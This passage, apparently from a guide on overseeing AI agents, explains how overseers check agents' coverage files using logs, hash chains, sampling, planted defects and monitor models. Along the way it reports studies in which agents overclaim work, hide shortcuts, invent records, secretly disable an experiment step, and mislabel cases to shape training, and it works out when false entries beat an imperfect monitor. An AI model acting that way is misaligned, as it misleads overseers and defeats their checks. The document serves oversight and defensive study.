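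| Cross-reference | Read three sources individually, compare them and then decide | 20% |
| Interleaved reporting | Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Audit trail | Record a reason for each decision | 97% |

Shin attributes the pattern to what training rewards. Giving a detailed reason makes the text look better to a human grader, while reading files one by one barely changes the text. Another explanation is that an agent can satisfy a request for an audit trail just by writing one. The 97% figure measures whether agents attached a reason to their decisions, not whether the reasons were true. Agents may therefore readily fill in a coverage file without doing the work it describes.

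When Shin removed the tools for batching the work, average compliance with the file-reading instruction rose from 0% to 74.7% across only three models. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini reached 100%, but Llama 3.3 reached only 24%. The rise is partly mechanical, since an agent without a batch tool has fewer ways to break the rule. But agents also usually skipped the masking in the privacy task, which had no batch tool, so the availability of a shortcut doesn't fully explain why agents skip required steps.

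The 0% comes from the default wording, which Shin summarises as "check these files". When the prompt said "do NOT batch read", four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o still never complied, and Llama 3.3 complied 10% of the time. In a separate experiment, a single correction partway through made agents comply in all 30 sessions that used the default wording. Shin worked alone and used models from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

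### What the information theorem proves

Shin also claims to prove that nobody can detect the gap from text alone, whether the reader is a person or a future model. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let B be what the agent did, Y its report, and f(Y) any verdict that a reader reaches from the report. Then

I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that a reader can't get more information about the agent's behaviour out of the report than the report contains. It doesn't say that the report contains none.

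An invented set of 100 file reviews shows the difference.

| The report describes the review as | Agent read every file | Agent left files unread |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 45 | 15 |
| Partial | 5 | 35 |

Half of the agents read everything, so someone guessing without the reports would be right half the time. A reader who believes the reports would be right in 80 of the 100 cases, which is much better. The labels "complete" and "partial" provide only about 0.3 bits of information about whether an agent read everything, and certainty would require 1 bit.

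Shin reaches the stronger conclusion by redefining the gap as the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict:

D = B − E[B | Y]

E[B | Y] is the best prediction of the behaviour B from the report Y, and D is B minus that prediction. The proof assumes that D is independent of Y. In the example, B is 1 if the agent read everything and 0 if it didn't. After a "complete" report, the best prediction is 45/60, or 0.75, so D is either 0.25 or −0.75. After a "partial" report, the best prediction is 0.125, so D is either 0.875 or −0.125. The assumption fails because D depends on the report.

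With a yes-or-no behaviour like this one, the assumption can hold only if the reports fully determine the behaviour or give no information about it. Shin excludes the first case, so the proof has to assume that the reports are uninformative. With a graded behaviour, such as the share of files read, the assumption can be true of informative reports, but the theorem then means only that a reader can't recover the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't reveal.

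Shin's test of readers doesn't settle the question either. Nine people read text from 29 sessions without the logs, and their majority verdict was wrong on all 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Random guesses among the three possible answers would be right about a third of the time, so the readers seem to have been too suspicious as well as short of information. Language models were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, which is better than random guessing, but labelling every session compliant would have scored about 52%.

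OverclaimBench gives better evidence that reports can be informative. When agents left a review incomplete, they admitted it about a fifth of the time. They didn't admit it in the other cases, so their reports are an unreliable substitute for the log.

In a second theorem, Shin claims that a compliance gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. The proof shows only that an agent can get the same reward whether or not it keeps its promise. To conclude that agents will break the promise, Shin also assumes that training favours whatever takes less effort. That assumption is plausible and fits the results, but it doesn't make the gap inevitable.

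### Why evidence pointers avoid the limit

The inequality implies that an overseer who has only the notes can't recover facts they lack, even with a better judge or prompt. If an evidence pointer leads her to open log entry 41 to check a row, she can also use what the log contains, so her verdict is no longer limited by what is in the notes. Shin's software, which read the logs, classified at least 95% of sessions correctly when it only had to decide whether the agent had complied.

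A pointer to the log adds little if nobody follows it, because an agent can write "log entry 41" as easily as "done". A distinctive line quoted from the file is some evidence even before anyone checks the log, because the line would be hard to guess, so the agent probably saw it. But the quotation doesn't show that the agent read the rest of the file, and the overseer can rely on it only as far as they are confident that the line is really there.

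### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

An accident at Google shows how training can make written text less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Dragan and Popa described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. They gave it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, in a passage that Cheng quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model.

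During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Someone monitoring only the words would have thought the model was improving. Over the same period, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the change would then have been in what the model disclosed, and very little in the direction the penalty was meant to produce.

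In a comparable run, after Google removed the reasoning from view, the model discussed hacking at about the same rate throughout. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline, although the evidence comes from small runs. The result also agrees with OpenAI's earlier experiment, in which the monitor's verdict was part of the reward. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a modest amount of this training made agents more capable and better behaved, but that with too much, they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating.

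### Training agents on how complete their notes look

A developer could easily create the same pressure on notes. Suppose a grader sees the coverage file and takes off points for every row marked "not reached". The agent can avoid the penalty by reading the file that row refers to or by changing the label, and changing the label takes much less work. In Google's run, the model could similarly either give up a shortcut or stop mentioning it.

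Adding a monitor that checks some of the rows helps only if it catches enough of the false ones. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses agents that earn a reward for completing a mission and pay a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a broken safety rule. Training favours breaking the rule whenever that brings more reward on average, even after penalties. Applied to a coverage file, this means that a false row pays if

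reward for "read in full" − chance of detection × penalty > reward for "not reached"

Suppose "read in full" earns 10 points, an honest "not reached" earns 7, and the penalty for a false row that is caught is 20. The agent then scores higher on average by lying if the monitor catches fewer than 15% of false rows. The developer can raise the penalty or check more rows, but Baum warns that further training may also make the agent better at evading the monitor. His argument about incentives doesn't show how quickly a real agent would learn to do this.

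Comparing the notes with the log is a better basis for a reward. The grader could give a row marked "not reached" full marks for accuracy if the log shows that the agent never opened the file, and score the amount of work separately. An agent that read 88 of 100 files would lose points for the 12 it missed, but not for admitting that it missed them. It would still have a reason to do the work, and it would gain nothing by hiding the gap as long as the comparison was reliable.

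Comparing an agent's notes with its log works only for statuses that leave evidence in the log, and the agent's reasons often leave none. Baum argues that training can favour motivated reasoning even when the reward doesn't evaluate the reasoning directly. An agent trained this way might learn to conclude that an unread folder is out of scope and give that as its reason for skipping it. The user could confirm from the log that the agent hadn't opened the folder, but would still have to judge whether the reason was good.

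## What happens when agents can edit their own notes?

An accurate entry can disappear before anyone checks it. Agents often lose items when they condense or rewrite their notes, especially limits on the task. Researchers have also seen agents falsify records, mostly in tests designed to provoke it. Software can prevent many of these changes or make them visible, but it can't ensure that an entry was accurate when the agent wrote it.

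### Correction, loss and alteration

Suppose that during the billing-service audit, the scaffold saves a copy of the coverage file whenever the agent changes it. An overseer who compares the copies might find these three changes:

| Kind of change | Before | After | Log between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest correction | refunds/history.py: read in full | refunds/history.py: searched | The agent rechecks its earlier call and finds that it was only a search |
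| Loss through summarising | 12 rows for the archive folder, all "not reached" | One line: "Archive folder: old exports, low priority" | The context window fills and the agent rewrites its notes |
| Alteration that hides a gap | cards/refund_export.py: not reached | cards/refund_export.py: read in full | No call opens the file |

If an agent changes a file's status from "not reached" to "read in full" without reading the file, the edit looks exactly like ordinary progress, because an honest agent makes the same edit after reading a file. To tell them apart, the overseer has to check the log for a call that opened the file. Lost rows are easier to spot, since many usually disappear in one edit.

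The history doesn't show why an agent changed its notes. An agent could hide 12 unread files by merging their entries into one vague line during a routine tidy-up, and the edit would look the same as a careless one. Either way, the user no longer knows which files are unread.

### How rewriting drops items

After the first compaction, each summary draws only on the previous one and whatever has happened since, so an item left out once is lost unless the agent can find it somewhere else. The same happens with a memory file if the model rewrites the whole file at every update instead of changing one entry.

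In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe an extreme case of what they call context collapse. A model working on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, kept a file of useful strategies and rewrote all of it at each step. At step 60 the file held 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. One step later the file held 122 tokens and accuracy was 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any such file.

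A check on file size would catch a loss of more than 99%, but not the loss of one row in 500. Zhang, Hu and colleagues instead keep the notes as separate entries, each with an identifier. A model proposes small additions and ordinary code merges them into the file, so no model rewrites the whole file. A coverage file already has this structure if the agent updates it row by row.

Smaller losses can add up over many updates. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it could solve without notes. The model was given the correct solutions and updated a file of lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved 52.6% of the same puzzles when using the file. It still solved every puzzle when it wrote its lessons from all of them at once, so the repeated updating caused the decline, not the material.

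### What survives a summary

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested summaries by how well an agent could continue a task from them. They chose 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway through, had one of twelve models cut the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue with only as many actions as the original run had left. The success rate fell to between 46.0% and 68.5%, depending on which model wrote the summary, and was highest with summaries by Claude Opus 5.

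The effect of compaction depended heavily on where the agent's progress was stored. In coding tasks, the average success rate rose from 64.0% when compaction came a quarter of the way through to 86.1% when it came at three-quarters, because the finished code was still in the repository. Over the same range, the rate in web research fell from 52.9% to 34.6%, because most of what the agent had learned existed only in the history. Reviewing files is more like web research in this respect, since reading a file changes nothing on disk.

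When a summary left out something critical, failed runs were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work, which wastes effort but leaves no gap in the work. It is more dangerous for a summary to present an open question as settled, as the false "archive folder: done" entry did in the earlier example. This happened in 56.7% of the failed runs that stopped early.

*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that after compaction, an agent can't distinguish a plan that the summarising model wrote from something the environment established, so it may treat the plan as a fact. The paper proposes comparing the summary with the history while the history is still available, and removing any entry that the history doesn't support.

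Summaries can also omit rules about how to work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the instructions for summarising explicitly asked for constraints to be kept, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of that rise may reflect which runs lasted long enough to reach the later summaries, since GPT-5.3-Codex omitted far more rules per summary (2.73) than Claude Opus 4.6 (0.51).

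Salle and colleagues also looked at 269 instructions from real users in 44 coding sessions. The next summary omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from the files it has written, but those files don't show what it was told to leave alone. They also wouldn't help it recover a lost row marked "not reached", although none of these experiments followed such rows.

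Estimates of the overall loss vary widely. In those real sessions, 81% of the instructions survived. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in conversations of about 100,000 tokens and found that only 17% survived (*Lost in Context Compaction*). They mostly used smaller open-weight models to write the summaries, which probably explains much of the difference. But no summariser they tried kept more than 28.6% of the instructions that occurred naturally in a set of coding runs.

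The missing instructions affected what agents did. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until instructed. In each of 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary left out the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with unapproved deletions fell to 13.

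Wang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of the planted instructions through compaction by extracting them, storing them separately from the summary and adding them back afterwards. This is good evidence for keeping a coverage file outside the summary too. The scaffold can show the agent the current file after each compaction, so that rows survive even if the summary omits them.

### Records that agents falsified

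Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, looked for misconduct in real coding sessions. Its paper *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that agents severely oversold their work in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection used in several earlier studies. They seriously weakened tests, reviews or other monitoring without permission in 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat sessions. Both rates were close to zero in sessions from Transluce's own staff. Only some of the behaviour counted in these figures involved changing a record.

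In one case, an agent was supposed to interview the user and save the answers in a file that other agents would treat as final. The question tool was broken and returned nothing all 16 times the agent used it. The agent invented the user's choices, wrote them into the file and committed it. The user later asked where the answers had come from. No one had tampered with the file, and its version history would have recorded the invented answers as written.

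Simulations provide clearer examples of agents changing existing records. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had agents work for a failing company's founder, who had paid himself $35,000. In one run, he asked the agent to remove the payment from the company's list of assets, and it replaced the line with a general reserve. Across 13 models, agents tampered with records in 119 of 260 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in none of their 20 runs each, while DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20. These agents were helping a user conceal something, not hiding their own unfinished work.

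In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a planned experiment on an AI model and, on its own initiative, secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the run that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, it disabled the key step and reported in a posted summary that the job had completed successfully. It admitted the change only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved inputs. Kimi K2.6 made one covert change in 20 runs, and the other ten models made none in 200 runs.

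Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios in which models would fail, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary work. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

Developers' own monitoring has found less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of the model's internal use found no attempts to evade oversight. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions contained attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. This figure can't be compared directly with Transluce's per-session rates, because one session contains many completions. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview records an earlier version of that model breaking a rule and then hiding that it had done so, according to notes published as *Claude Code*.

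No one seems to have published a figure for how often agents falsify their own lists of unfinished work. Logs need protection too, because METR found falsified tool calls in some transcripts of the OpenAI incident mentioned earlier.

### Limiting what the agent can change

According to Knowledge Atlas, a set of online notes, an agent using the Anthropic feature list described earlier may change only the "passes" field and must not delete or edit the test descriptions. Without such a rule, an agent could make a failing feature pass by rewriting its test to be easier.

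The file format may also help. Anthropic's engineers stored the list as JSON, a format in which every value has a named field, instead of Markdown, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. ZenML, which keeps a database of such projects, reports that the model was less likely to modify or delete JSON entries improperly. This is an observation from practice, without published rates. A short script can also confirm that every original entry is still in the JSON file.

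An instruction not to edit is still only a request. The scaffold can enforce it by keeping the file itself and having the agent change statuses through a dedicated tool, as suggested earlier. But if the agent can also write to the file directly, it can bypass the tool. Other protections limit the damage in different ways:

| Protection | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
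| Agent can change only the status field | The list still has its original items | Whether the statuses are true |
| Append-only file | Earlier entries are still there | Whether they were true, and what the agent never entered |
| Version history | What changed between saved versions, and when | Changes made and undone between saves |
| Storage outside the agent's reach | The agent has not altered the record since saving it | Whether someone else with access has |
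| Hash chain, with the last hash kept elsewhere | No one has changed, removed or reordered entries since then | Whether the entries were true |

In an append-only file, the agent changes an item's status by adding a new entry, and the latest entry gives the current status. Version history provides a similar record for a file that the agent can edit freely, but only if the agent can't alter the history. An agent with full control of a git repository can replace earlier commits, so the scaffold should send each version to a copy that the agent can't overwrite. The log in Anthropic's hosted service, described earlier, is append-only and stored where the agent can't change it.

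### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes changes detectable even if someone gains access to the stored file. A hash function turns any text into a short code. In a chain, the code for each entry depends on both that entry and the code before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

This toy hash chain can be checked by hand. It starts from 0, and each step multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number of characters in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. In the last column, someone has changed the second entry from "not reached" to "read in full", which makes it one character longer.

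| Entry | Characters | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| storage.py: read in full | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| history.py: not reached | 23 | 91 | 92 |
| export.py: skipped | 18 | 55 | 62 |

The second hash was 7 × 24 + 23 = 191, which leaves 91. After the change it is 192, which leaves 92. The third entry's text is unchanged, but its hash goes from 55 to 62 because it depends on the second hash.

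If whoever changed the entry leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates them will see that 91 is wrong. If whoever changed the entry also recalculates the whole chain, it becomes consistent again but ends in 62 instead of 55. An overseer can then detect the change only if they saved the original final hash somewhere else.

The toy function is easy to defeat, since any other 23-character entry would give the same result. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

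An intact chain can still contain a false entry. If the agent never opened storage.py, the first entry was false when it was written, and the chain shows only that no one has changed it since. The chain also can't reveal a fourth file that the agent never entered, so the overseer still needs the required list.

Agents sometimes enter a false label because of its consequences. Lynch and colleagues showed models cases in which another AI had clearly refused its operator's instructions, and asked whether it had complied. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls when it was told that the label "non-compliant" would be used to train such refusals away. The rate fell to 3.3% when the researchers reversed the consequence. The refusals concerned mass surveillance and distress in AI systems, so agents might not mislabel a skipped file in the same way. With a stricter definition of the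 labels, Opus 4.8 labelled 92.2% of cases correctly even with the original consequence, which supports the earlier suggestion to define statuses strictly.

### The rule for financial auditors

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because they write the record of their own work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of public companies. Its standard *AS 1215* requires their documentation to show that the work was done, and to identify who did it, who reviewed it and when.

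The auditor must finish the necessary procedures before releasing the audit report. The firm then has up to 14 days to assemble the final file. After that date, no one may delete or discard anything. Auditors can still add material, but they must record the date, the preparer's name and the reason for each addition. The firm keeps the file for seven years.

The standard also covers missing records. If it later appears that an auditor may have skipped a procedure, the auditor must show with persuasive evidence that the work was sufficient, and a spoken explanation alone isn't enough. For an agent, this would mean that a blank evidence pointer counts against the claim of "done" until the log supports that claim, however plausible the agent's explanation.

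A scaffold could freeze the coverage file as soon as the agent submits its final report, since it needs no time to assemble the papers as auditors do. But that would not stop an agent from deleting awkward rows just before it reports. Even before their deadline for assembling the papers, auditors must keep any information they have identified on significant issues that contradicts their final conclusions. The scaffold can save every version of the coverage file from the start.

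### The cost of freezing notes

An agent that can't correct its notes may carry an error, such as a folder wrongly marked "done", into every later session. Agents also need to update their checklists when they have a good reason to change their plans.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured how different editing rules affected GPT-5.4 on a long stream of visual puzzles:

| What the model could do with its notes | Accuracy |
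|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the earlier ones hidden while it wrote | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records instead of writing notes | 76.6% |

Banning rewrites helped, but when the agent could see its earlier notes, letting it delete notes added another 14 points. Bad lessons left in the file influenced later ones. The notes were about solving puzzles, and a coverage file may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to make an agent read every outdated entry it has written.

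Auditors want to prevent deletion, so the agent and the overseer need different views of the same record. The scaffold can keep every entry permanently and show the agent only the current status of each item. To correct a status, the agent adds an entry with the new status, the reason and a pointer to the log, much as an auditor adds a dated explanation. The overseer can still read the old entry, but it doesn't mislead the agent in the next session.

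Keeping the full record doesn't have to make an agent perform worse. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. In tests of reproducing research papers, the two models with million-token context windows scored about the same as before, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model had only a few runs.

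The agent can also use the permanent record to repair its working notes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes regularly comparing an agent's editable memory with an unchangeable record so that small distortions don't build up. In the billing-service audit, the scaffold could do this at the start of each session by checking the rows marked "read in full" against the log and reopening any that the log doesn't support.

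## How can an overseer check a coverage file without redoing the work?

Software can compare a coverage file with the required list and the tool-call log to find missing rows and files the agent never opened. The log can't show whether the agent examined a file properly, so the overseer has to check some entries by hand or plant defects for the agent to find. People and monitoring models both miss many problems when they check agents' work. None of these checks reveals a requirement that nobody listed.

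### Comparing three lists

Suppose the agent auditing the billing service has submitted its coverage file. The overseer compares three sets of files:

- Required: the 100 files in the folder, from a listing that a script saved before the agent started.
- Claimed: the files the agent marks as read.
- Supported: the files whose text appears in the log's tool results.

The coverage file has 94 rows. The agent marks 86 files as read, gives reasons for skipping 5, and leaves 3 rows blank. The log contains text from 74 of those 86 files and from no others in the folder.

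| What the overseer uses | New gaps | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The coverage file alone | 8 (5 skipped, 3 blank) | 8 |
| The folder listing as well | 6 files with no row | 14 |
| The log as well | 12 files marked as read without support | 26 |

The agent therefore read 74 of the 100 files, but someone who saw only the coverage file would think it had read 86 of 94. Of the 26 unread files, 5 have a stated reason and 3 have a visible blank. The other 18 are silent omissions, and 12 of those are also overclaims.

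The software should compare file names, not totals. An agent that missed six of 100 files could still bring its count up to 100 by adding rows for six files from another folder.

Comparing the folder listing with the log would reveal all 26 gaps in one step, without the coverage file. The file adds the agent's account of each gap. The overseer can accept or overrule the five reasons and send the agent back for the three blanks. The 12 false entries are a reason to doubt the agent's other claims, including those the log can't confirm.

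She should first check that the 12 entries really are false, because the scaffold may have failed to record some calls. LEDGER, the review system built by Kim and colleagues, lists recording errors in a separate view so that a reviewer can tell them apart from the agent's mistakes.

### Checking a sample by hand

Software can compare all 86 entries with the log, so that comparison needs no sampling. But suppose the agent had marked 86 files "checked for missing permission checks", and 12 of those entries were false. The log can't show which entries are false, so the overseer has to review files herself, and she has time for only a random sample of 20.

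The hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement, gives her chance of finding at least one false entry:

chance = 1 − choose(*N* − *K*, *n*) ÷ choose(*N*, *n*)

Here *N* is the number of entries, *K* the number that are false, and *n* the number she checks. The function choose(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that every entry she checks is true. With 86 entries, 12 of them false, and 20 checks, it comes to about 0.03, so she finds at least one false entry about 97% of the time.

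| False entries among the 86 | Chance that 20 checks find at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 12 | 97% |

Checking a sample is a good way to detect an unreliable coverage file, but it can easily miss a particular false entry. If only one of the 86 entries is false, she would have to check 82 to have a 95% chance of catching it. Even if 12 are false, her 20 checks will find fewer than three of them on average. Once she finds one, she should either have the agent redo the work or check the remaining entries herself.

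If the overseer finds no false entries in her sample, she can be 95% confident that the coverage file has no more than ten. Because it could still have that many, she may want to check every file that handles card numbers and sample only the rest.

The formula also assumes that she recognises every false entry she looks at. If she recognises only half, her chance of catching at least one of the 12 falls to 78%, and her chance of catching the error when only one entry is false falls to 12%. The agent must not know in advance which entries she will check, so she should draw the sample after it submits the file.

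### What the log leaves open

A log entry for opening a file doesn't prove that the agent read all of it. The tool may have cut off a long file, or the agent may have asked for only a few lines. Software can detect both problems by checking the tool results for missing lines whenever the agent marks a file "read in full".

The agent may not have understood what it read, even if every line reached it. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models 41 questions about a collection of invented financial documents. Each model answered once with only the relevant documents and once with the whole collection, and repeated the exercise three times. With the whole collection, accuracy fell for all six models, by 4.1 to 17.8 percentage points, even though the agents made 1.6 to 3.2 times as many tool calls. An audit found that some of the study's conclusions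 depended on how the automatic grader scored answers, so small differences between models mean little.

Sánchez points out that an overseer can't tell from a wrong answer alone what went wrong. The agent may not have found the document, may have found it without seeing the right passage, or may have misread the passage. A complete log can show whether the agent opened the document and received the passage, but it can't distinguish a misreading from a failure to pay attention.

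Sometimes the records conflict. In an example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), an agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. Because the account is shared and no surviving record identifies the sender, the verdict is "undecidable".

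*Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that a log missing its last entries is still well-formed, so a verifier needs an independent record of how many entries there should be. It also warns against software that treats "could not tell" as a pass. A checker for coverage files should have a separate result for entries it can't decide, so that it doesn't confirm an entry as "read" when evidence is missing.

### Planting defects to test depth

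To test how closely an agent examines files, an overseer can add known defects to a copy of the project and see which ones the agent reports. If the agent misses a defect in a file that the log shows it received in full, the overseer has evidence of shallow work that the log alone could not provide.

A planted defect is a poor test if it is obvious or if ordinary software tests reveal it. Sun and colleagues describe how they made subtle defects for SilentSwap, a set of 500 changes planted in 100 software projects. Each change makes the code depart from its documentation, for instance by accepting an answer with a similar meaning where the documentation requires an exact match. The project's existing tests must pass before and after the change. A special test must pass on the original code and fail on the altered version, which shows that the behaviour changed. Every project has five changes,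 so the researchers also confirmed that each special test responded only to its own change.

Planted defects can also help an overseer estimate how many real ones an agent missed. Suppose the agent finds 6 of 10 planted defects and 9 real ones. If real defects are as hard to find as planted ones, the agent found about 60% of the real ones too, so there are probably about 15 in total, with about 6 of them still undiscovered.

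That assumption is often doubtful, because people tend to plant the kinds of defect they already know about. An agent may also realise that a defect is artificial and work harder than usual, or assume that the whole job is a test. Ten planted defects test the agent's attention in at most ten files. If the agent had examined 12 of 86 files carelessly, ten randomly placed defects would have an 80% chance of putting at least one in those 12. The overseer also has to keep the altered copy separate from the real project and leave the planted defects out of the final report.

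### Monitors that look for unreported decisions

A second model could do some of the checking. AgentMonBench, an October 2026 benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests whether monitoring models notice decisions that a user ought to know about. SilentSwap is one of its three subsets, each with 100 examples.

| Subset | Material | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Software projects with 484 conditions deleted from their requirements documents | Choices in the code that the document no longer specifies |
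| SilentSwap | Software projects with 500 planted changes | Code that departs from the document |
| FeedbackTrace | Real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something | The decision the user should have been asked to confirm |

In one FeedbackTrace example, the agent's cleanup routine deletes saved data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor sees the session up to that point but not the user's complaint.

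The researchers compared two ways of giving monitors this material. In the baseline, the monitor searched and read the project files directly, or read the session from start to finish. The other method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG), organises the material first:

1. Ordinary code splits the material into small pieces, such as one statement in a program or one tool call with its result, and records where each came from.
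2. It groups the pieces that belong to the same activity. For a session, these are the user's request, the agent's actions and its response.
3. It sorts the groups by function or task and links related ones, for example where one function calls another.
4. For a software project, it ranks the files by how well they match the requirements document. The monitor chooses which files to read, and receives the directly connected code as well. For a session, the monitor gets the whole history arranged by task.

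The monitor then makes its own judgement and cites the original pieces as evidence. The table gives one measure from each subset, on a scale from 0 to 1, first without the graph and then with it.

| Monitor | SpecGAP: deleted conditions identified (F1) | SilentSwap: changed lines located | FeedbackTrace: decision identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.250 → 0.326 | 0.403 → 0.455 | 0.460 → 0.485 |
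| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.275 → 0.392 | 0.417 → 0.623 | 0.513 → 0.508 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.456 → 0.505 | 0.464 → 0.671 | 0.480 → 0.493 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.328 → 0.331 | 0.294 → 0.425 | 0.378 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.376 → 0.372 | 0.262 → 0.492 | 0.415 → 0.480 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.123 → 0.218 | 0.288 → 0.408 | 0.258 → 0.280 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.494 → 0.558 | 0.555 → 0.681 | 0.420 → 0.505 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.481 → 0.526 | 0.560 → 0.708 | 0.443 → 0.518 |

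The graph improved 22 of these 24 scores, most consistently those for locating changed code. The location score is the most reliable of the three measures because software calculates it from line numbers. The other two average the verdicts of two judging models, and such judges can be lenient.

Even with the graph, the monitors missed a lot. On SilentSwap, their instructions also gave the exact number of changes in each project (five), which a real overseer wouldn't have. But the researchers ran the monitors with reasoning turned off or set low, so the same models might do better with more reasoning.

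The main scores don't count false alarms, so Sun and colleagues ran a separate test with three of the monitors. Half the examples contained a decision worth disclosing. On real sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94% of the examples with such a decision and 84% of those without one, so its alarms were almost useless for telling them apart. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16% with the graph, compared with 46% and 36% without it, so the graph helped it mostly by reducing false alarms.

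The monitors did worse on longer sessions. Without the graph, three of them, on average, cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 66.7% of the shortest third of sessions but only 42.2% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by 10.8 percentage points.

When these three monitors failed while using the graph, they had usually received the evidence they needed. With one of the judging models scoring the answers, the monitors had the relevant code in 74% to 81% of their SpecGAP failures and the relevant evidence in all of their FeedbackTrace failures. A log of these runs would have shown that the monitors received the right material, but not that they had failed to recognize its significance.

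A small trial suggests how such a review could improve an agent's own report. Sun and colleagues gave Codex five research tasks, each once with a review step based on the graph and once without. In one task, Codex had to confirm that a program could reach a live online service. It reported that all four checks had passed when it worked without the review. With the review, it told the user that the checks had reused a stored response and that no live request had been made. A coverage file that cited those four passing checks would have looked well supported. The trial had only one pair of runs per task, so it can't show how often the review would help.

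### When the requirement itself is missing

Of the three subsets, SpecGAP is closest to the problem of an incomplete required list. Kimi K3 scored highest, but according to one judging model it failed to fully identify 258 of the 484 deleted conditions.

Monitors can find a deleted condition only because the code still follows it. In the earlier example of a missing rule for scoring unanswered questions, the program still has to score them, so a monitor can notice that the document omits the rule. But if an agent had worked from the shortened document and never handled unanswered questions, neither the document nor the code would contain the rule.

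Comparing the three lists would also miss a second folder of card-processing code that nobody mentioned. To find it, the overseer would need another source, such as a diagram of the company's systems or a person who knows about the folder.

Monitors may be more useful here for suggesting questions to ask the user. In SpecGAP, they also had to suggest a question to settle each missing condition. For the conditions they identified, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 wrote questions that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 with the graph. An overseer could run such a monitor on the request before the agent starts and pass its questions to the user, but the monitor would have less information without finished code to compare with the document.

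### Linking each claim to its evidence

An overseer also needs to know that an evidence pointer leads to the right evidence. Three recent systems automate different parts of this check.

| System | What software checks | What it leaves to a model or a person | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGER | Keeps the session records in order and linked to the transcript | Which records support which claim | Two worked examples, with no accuracy figures |
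| Actions with Receipts | Whether the claim, the quoted source and the log belong together | Whether the source supports the claim | Caught 1,275 of 1,280 substitutions |
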